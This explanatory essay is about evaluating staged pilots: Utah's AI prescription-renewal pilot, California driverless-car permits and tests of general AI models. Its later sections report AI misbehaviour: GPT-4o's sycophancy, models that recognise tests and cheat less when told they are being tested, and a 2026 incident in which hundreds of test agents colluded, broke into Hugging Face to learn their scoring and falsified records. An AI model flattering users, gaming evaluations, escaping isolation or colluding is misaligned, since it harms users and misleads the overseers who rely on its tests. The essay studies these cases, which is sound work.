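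The adoption levels tested have to be far apart. Suppose investigators know that harm has one part proportional to the share of people using the technology, s, and another proportional to s², and they measure harm at 1% and 2% adoption. If the second measurement is 10% too low or too high, their forecast for full adoption is £31 million or £71 million. With measurements at 1% and 50%, the same error gives £46 million or £56 million. But if a new kind of harm starts only at 80% adoption, it will not appear even in the towns at 75%.

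Testing a technology at high levels of use also exposes more people to any harm it causes, so regulators may prefer to study places where use has already grown. To study effects on animals that travel long distances, the National Research Council suggested comparing areas where farmers plant a crop heavily with areas where they plant less of it. This costs less than a randomised trial, but farmers may plant more of an insect-resistant crop where pests are worse, in which case the areas already differed before farmers planted it.

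### National markets and slow change

Regional trials can't measure effects that spread through a whole country. If every farmer in one region plants a higher-yielding seed, they sell their grain at a price that depends mostly on other regions, so the trial doesn't measure the fall in price that would follow national adoption. In Kenya, the teachers' union was in dispute with the national government, so researchers couldn't observe the programme in any school unaffected by the dispute. Economists can model such effects, or they can compare the country before and after adoption, although other things change over the same period.

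Even a large trial can miss harms that take years to develop. The Genetic Literacy Project (2017) reported that in the 16 cases of practical resistance known by 2016, pests took just over five years on average to adapt. A two-year trial would probably have missed most of them, however many regions it covered. Regulators can introduce a technology region by region in random order and compare early regions with later ones. But the comparison ends when the last region joins, so a three-year rollout will not reveal a harm that takes ten years to develop.

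Models can extend a trial's results if investigators understand the mechanism. Researchers surveyed birds on some of the fields in the Farm Scale Evaluations and found more seed-eating birds where there were more weed seeds. But birds feed across many farms, so these counts could not show what would happen to a national population. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Organisms, Wildlife, and Habitat* describes models based on the trial data that predicted a change in conservation status for only one of 39 bird species. The accuracy of that forecast depends on assumptions about how birds cope with less food across the whole countryside, and a comparison of half-fields can't test those assumptions.

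Monitoring after release can catch some slow harms early. Scientists can measure how common resistance genes are before a crop starts to fail, and regulators can then require larger refuges. Snow and colleagues recommended monitoring where there was reason to suspect a problem, but also wanted regulators to block large-scale release if too little was known about the risks, because strict confinement is often impossible afterwards. Monitoring also has to start early enough to provide a baseline. In 2010, about 14 years after US farmers began planting these crops widely, the National Research Council found that the size of their environmental effects could not be calculated in some cases because nobody had been monitoring the wider landscape.

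## Reading a staged pilot: AI prescription renewals and driverless cars

When regulators release a technology in stages, each new stage usually removes a protection, such as a doctor who checks every prescription or a driver who can take the wheel. The previous stage's results came from using the technology with that protection in place, so a regulator who opens the next stage is assuming that the results will stay good without it.

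### Utah's three phases

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in such decisions. The programme runs in the state's regulatory sandbox.

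Patients prove their identity online and photograph their pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

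The rules are in a contract signed in October 2025, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The contract lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | What the next phase assumes |
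|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it | The AI's decisions are safe without correction |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | Checking a small sample will catch any new problem |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | – |

Two published accounts give numbers that differ from the contract's. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note, describes doctors reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Under the contract, the limit is the first 250 patients overall. The contract lists nine drug classes, so the law firm's version would have required 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but under the contract doctors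 review every case in that phase.

The contract lists the measures that Doctronic must report but sets no pass mark for any of them. In phase one, these measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. In April 2026 the state wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can begin (Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026)). It didn't specify how much disagreement between doctors and the AI would be too much. Officials could therefore open phase two at 80% agreement or refuse to at 98% without breaching the contract.

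The pilot does little to track health outcomes. The contract requires a review of clinical outcomes once a year, and it lasts only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Otherwise, the state learns of a harmed patient only if someone complains or Doctronic finds out and reports it.

### How often doctors agreed with the AI

The state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information first, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%.

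Together, these figures mean the AI and the doctor agreed in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). An unsuitable renewal matters more than an unnecessary referral, because it could injure someone, while the referral takes up some of a doctor's time. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them.

Two higher figures are also quoted. One, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals the first accepted and questioned 9% of them, only 83% of all recommended renewals would have satisfied both doctors. The 91% figure is the better guide to how often a single reviewer accepted the AI's recommendation.

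The other figure, 99.2%, appears in Doctronic's proposal. It is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which the company's two founders co-wrote. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal requires judging whether a drug that someone has taken for years still suits them, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the AI will perform in the Utah pilot.

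Doctors also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement would be an unfair standard. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. This is encouraging evidence about the AI's judgement, at least on the information it had collected.

### What 250 patients can rule out

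After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If phase one ends with 250 patients and still no serious incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the rate of serious incidents. If phase two also ends without one, the limit falls to 0.24%, based on all 1,250 patients. In a service with 100,000 patients, those limits correspond to 1,200 and 240 serious incidents.

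The limits are also averages over a very mixed list of drugs. Five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar drugs that prevent clots, and they can cause dangerous bleeding. If patients were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of them. Seven patients without a serious incident would still be compatible with a rate of 35%. It therefore matters whether the 250 are counted overall or in each class. With 250 patients in each class, the 1.2% limit would apply to blood thinners separately, because patients on vitamins wouldn't count toward that class's 250.

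The state found its clearest safety problem through expert review rather than by counting cases. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, was on the original list, and members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it and several other drugs. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and tightening the checks on others. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The later slides show that one drug was removed from the list. A pilot might need thousands of patients to reveal a danger that experts can spot in an afternoon by reading a list of 192 drugs.

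### Results with a doctor and without one

A doctor who checks each renewal also changes the result. Suppose the AI recommends a dangerous renewal for 5% of patients, and doctors stop nine out of ten of these. Then only 0.5% of patients receive a dangerous prescription, and there is a 29% chance that none of the first 250 do. Without the doctors, about 12 of the 250 would. A regulator who looked only at incidents could easily conclude, wrongly, that the AI was safe on its own.

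Utah has better evidence than incident counts, because it also records what the AI recommended before the doctor stepped in. Doctors questioned about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests, which gives an estimate of how many such renewals would go out unchecked in phase two. But this estimate leaves out any mistake that the doctor and the AI both make.

The doctor and the AI are likely to make the same mistakes because the doctor judges each case on information the AI has gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that can be unsafe for people with failing kidneys. The patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last refill, but the patient doesn't know or doesn't mention it. Surescripts lists the drugs that pharmacies dispensed but has no blood tests, so the AI recommends renewal. The doctor sees the same answers and agrees, and the renewal counts as a success in the pilot.

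The state considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record for renewals. It instead recommended encouraging patients to share the record, because a requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The memorandum points out that ordinary refills often involve little checking too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file.

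That point about the comparator is fair, but the memorandum also says that a full record matters most in chronic illness. According to the memorandum, there is little precise national data on how carefully doctors review each refill. The pilot won't fill this gap, because it has no control group of patients who renew in the usual way. Without one, investigators also can't tell whether the AI helps people keep taking their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed, but nobody knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. Patients who choose an AI service may also be healthier, or better at answering questions online, than those who don't.

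Doctors may also check less carefully when they see the AI's recommendation first. Under the contract, they review the AI's decision, and approving a decision is easier than reaching one independently. Doctronic could measure this effect by having some doctors decide before they see the recommendation. It could also slip in test cases that should fail review and count how many the doctors catch.

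In phase two, patients receive drugs on the AI's decision alone for the first time, although a doctor can still telephone to stop a bad renewal. How well this protects patients depends on how quickly the doctor reviews the prescription. The state's letter requires a review "soon after" the prescription is issued, and the contract sets no deadline. A patient who collects a 90-day supply on Monday may have taken several doses by the time a doctor objects on Friday.

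Phase three depends on sampling. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI issues 2,000 a month. A 10% sample covers 200 renewals and has an 18% chance of including a dangerous one, while a 5% sample has about a 10% chance. Sampling can show that the AI's overall quality has dropped, but it is poor at finding rare errors. Doctors would find more of those if they also reviewed every renewal of the riskiest drugs.

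### Who does the checking

Doctronic's own physicians, whose employer benefits from a high agreement rate, reviewed the cases behind the published results. They may be conscientious, and they questioned 9% of recommendations, so they were not approving everything. But if they overlooked a third of the renewals that an outside doctor would have questioned, the true agreement rate would be about 87% instead of 91%. Adding more cases would not correct this, because the same physicians would be judging them.

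The reviewers' other main finding, that many referrals were overcautious, also suits the company. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients, who would wait less. But a less cautious system might make mistakes that the current one avoids, and the phase one results would no longer apply to the product in use. The state's office wrote that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to see it reduced.

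Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, complained early in the pilot that there was little information on how well the AI performed and no plan for an independent evaluation (Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Utah has since started one. Independent doctors would remove the conflict of interest, but if they see only what the AI collected, they too will miss the patient with failing kidneys. To find such cases, they would need to see at least some patients' full medical records or follow up with those patients some months later.

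The state has also received a report from an outside "red team" of testers who tried to make the AI misbehave and found potential weaknesses. Officials concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that the AI could not dispense controlled substances.

### The dispute and the current phase

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's members called for the pilot's immediate suspension in an April 2026 letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

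Officials refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. That is a good reason to continue phase one but not to start phase two, which removes the doctor's review before each renewal.

In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. About a month later, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group.

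Utah has meanwhile used the same design for a harder task. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from another company, Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions for acne creams. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then review prescriptions for 500 patients daily after they are issued, and finally check a weekly sample. If the first 100 patients have no serious incident, the upper limit on the serious incident rate is 3%. That is a weak result for a new kind of decision, but an acne cream can do much less damage than a blood thinner, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. Utah also announced outside evaluators for its health care AI programme in October 2026 (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

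### California's permits for driverless cars

California lets companies remove the human driver in much the same order. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a trained driver behind the wheel, then without one, and finally allows commercial use. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the cars may carry passengers and charge them fares.

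The test driver has the same role as Utah's reviewing doctor. Companies had to report each year how often the driver took over, but this figure is hard to interpret. A company can lower it by choosing easier streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Once the driver takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done next. Engineers can simulate it, but a simulation is weaker evidence than Utah's written record of each recommendation.

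A test driver also hides the problem of stranded cars almost completely. If the software fails in the middle of a junction, the driver moves the car within seconds. Without a driver, the car blocks the road until someone fixes the problem remotely or comes to collect it. A company could test with drivers for millions of miles and learn very little about how much trouble its stranded cars would cause.

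### Cruise

Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors, went through all these stages in San Francisco. In 2022 it began charging for driverless rides at night in part of the city. On 10 August 2023 the Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

Driverless cars had already got in the way of emergency crews during the earlier stage. San Francisco's fire chief had counted 55 such incidents that year, and city officials opposed the expansion. A commissioner who voted for it acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

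The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed poor phone reception from a network overloaded by a music festival. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency. While it investigated, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

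On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it, but connection problems had interrupted the video and nobody had pointed out the dragging. Cruise kept only its permit to test with a driver,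 the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A smaller pilot would probably have missed the dragging. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. If such an accident happens once in 5 million miles, a pilot of 500,000 miles has a 10% chance of including one. Engineers could have found the fault much sooner with a targeted test, such as putting a dummy under a car on a closed track and watching what the software did after the collision.

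The stalls were different because they had already happened on a small scale during the night-time service. The regulators had evidence of them before the August vote and approved the expansion anyway.

The suspension also concerned the DMV's source of evidence, since the DMV, like Utah's office, depended on the company for most of what it knew. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one accident has reason to doubt the company's other safety reports, including those that got it through the earlier stages.

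### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city, some long enough to hold up traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and during the power cut so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and now said it would adapt them to its current size.

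Suppose that in a power cut each car drives for five minutes between requests for help, and a remote worker needs half a minute to answer one. Twenty workers can answer 40 requests a minute. A pilot with 50 cars sends about nine a minute, so each car waits about half a minute. With 800 cars, the same software and the same number of workers, requests pile up until the average wait is about 15 minutes and three-quarters of the fleet is standing still at any moment.

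A small pilot could not have produced this traffic jam, even during a power cut, but it could have shown how often cars send requests for help at dead traffic lights. From that rate, someone could have calculated how many workers a larger fleet would need. Waymo could also have rehearsed a power cut by sending its remote staff hundreds of simulated requests at once. The North Beach stalls had shown more than two years earlier that one local fault can stop many driverless cars together. A large earthquake could cut power and phone networks at the same time, just when ambulances need the roads.

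After the power cut, the Utilities Commission said it was looking into it, and Waymo kept its permits. A state law passed in 2024 dealt with part of the problem but applied only from July 2026. Emergency officials can now tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. The police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

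In November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left the rest of the permit in place, a narrower response than it had made to Cruise.

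## Judging tests of AI models

Utah and California each had to judge a system built for one task. Testing a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, differs from testing a drug in three ways. First, the model has no single task. A drug has a list of approved uses, but people use the same model for homework, company code and marital problems, and keep finding new uses after release. Second, an AI company may change its model several times a year, whereas a drug on sale contains the same compound that was tested in the trial. Third, AI models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some behave differently when they detect one.

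An AI model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, even without a new version number. SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regularly giving the same 542 biology prompts to a range of models. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. The safety results that companies publish at launch can't include later changes like this one.

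The product can also change during a test. SecureBio had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off rarely refused one set of hazardous requests, while variants with full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of those requests. The test probably made the product safer, but the earlier results no longer apply to it.

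### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR, which evaluates AI models. But good written answers don't show whether a beginner could use them in a laboratory.

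Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory.

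Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made each one.

Beginners with a search engine served as the control group, so the trial measured what AI adds beyond internet access. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

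| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group and five in the other group achieved. Chance easily explains this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

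The trial does rule out the effect that many experts expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, against 12% of the other group. If the true rate with AI were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people in the AI group would be about one in a million.

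The trial could have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

There were signs that AI helped with individual steps. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the investigators divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. A few able people in one group could therefore raise its figures for many steps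 at once.

Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight. AI most likely gave beginners modest help in mid-2025.

### Why the result is a snapshot

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025 AI. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to make much difference. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

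An old result can still be useful if the reason for it still holds. If the beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, better advice would help them little, and the result might hold for years. If they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result would hold only until the models improved.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the pieces and a method for joining them, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used the right pieces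 and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But bad advice caused some of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect that a repeat of the trial could find that models help more.

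The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would help a beginner. It gives a previously disputed baseline without AI and a way to measure later models against it. After learning the result, the forecasters expected only a small change in a 2026 repeat, with a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would succeed.

In the September *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This conclusion is more worrying than the trial's but doesn't contradict it, because Anthropic was judging a newer model and a user with some training, and it did not repeat the eight weeks of laboratory work.

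The trial also differed from real misuse in ways that bias the result in opposite directions. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to carry out the whole process, so real projects would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined person might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

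Even a perfect repeat of a trial would cover only one use of AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a separate randomised trial of whether AI helps people with cyberattacks, which RAND ran with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. A trial of whether AI helps expert biologists would need experts, who are harder to recruit, and a way to measure success in research that nobody has done before.

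In the post published by METR, one of the biology trial's authors proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quick tests that companies run on every model are still a good guide. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of some leading written tests, but took four people more than a year. The author limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model.

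### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.

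Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no score to support this, and none of the required tests measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on its numbers over its testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

A larger user test would probably not have helped. It would have shown more precisely how much people liked the new version, but not whether it was good for them. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and its A/B tests rely partly on the same ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so the training could encourage the model to agree with users too readily, which would then improve its test results. Drug trials that rely on surrogate outcomes have a similar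 weakness.

OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the parts may have caused the problem in combination, much as two drugs that are safe alone can be dangerous together.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few drug companies could withdraw a product so completely so quickly. But OpenAI couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

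OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. It would block a release even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The promise to act on testers' doubts is probably the most useful, because a test for sycophancy will not catch other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

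The company also admitted that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Because people's use of the product had changed since its release, even a thorough test in May 2024, when GPT-4o first appeared, could have missed the most sensitive use.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. The biology trial took almost eight months from its first session to its published results. OpenAI would have updated GPT-4o about three times during a trial that long, so the published results would have described an outdated version.

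### Models that recognise a test

Doctors in a blinded drug trial don't know who is taking the real drug, because knowing could affect how they treat and judge their patients. In a test of an AI model, the model itself may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Apollo Research found remarks about possibly being tested in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in one set of experiments on scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures in its review of earlier work. The study was written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government.

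How often models treat a task as a test depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models did so in under 5% of cases under every condition. But these figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones from the internal activity of all six models they examined.

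Li and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to judge which came from tests. If you pick one record of each kind at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest model does so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. For each of the three companies whose models were not open for download, the newest model did better than the company's older ones.

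Models are probably better at recognising a test when someone asks them about it than when they are unprompted. The real conversations in the study came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. A model that can recognise a test may not necessarily behave differently in it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they mention being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an effect that Anthropic found in 2025. When Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to reduce its remarks about being tested, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed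 to tempt it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that offered an easy way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the prompt, which stated that the task was part of a test of behaviour, cut this to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work, chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments, and calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a finding that test awareness hardly affects one model's behaviour may not apply to the next version.

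Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model of the same generation, supports the same conclusion. An automated review found signs that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

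Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real cases of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and does no harm in those. Developers will measure a rate of about 2%, however many times they repeat the test.

A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the evidence about rare harms. If a model causes no harm in 3,000 independent tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harm. If it recognised 80% of them as tests and behaved better as a result, only the other 600 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit on the rate in real use.

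A model may also behave worse in a test because nothing in it seems to have real consequences, as Li and colleagues point out. The product would then look more dangerous than it is. A regulator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore doesn't know which way to adjust the result. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the test.

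Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results alongside how easily models can recognise that test. A regulator would then at least know which results to trust less. The missing figure for real use would still have to come from monitoring the model after release.

### The July 2026 break-in

A test can cause harm while it is still running, as well as later, when someone relies on a wrong result. In July 2026, OpenAI was using hacking exercises to evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. During the test, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

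METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Investigators from METR and another research group spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of what the agents did.

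Some of the exercises were impossible because of design mistakes, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these exercises. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing answers. The agents joined in even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. In this case, the agents' attention to how they would be scored made their behaviour worse.

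Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this. According to METR, the agents did things together that none could have done alone, sometimes because one risked failing its own exercise to gather information for the rest. The damage resulted from the number of agents, and it appeared during the test because OpenAI was already running that many.

The incident also weakened the evidence from the test. Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the records METR checked, though only on a small scale. Investigators normally assume that the subjects of a trial can't edit its records.

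METR's account has limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, though METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

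The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic had described incidents similar to the break-in and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

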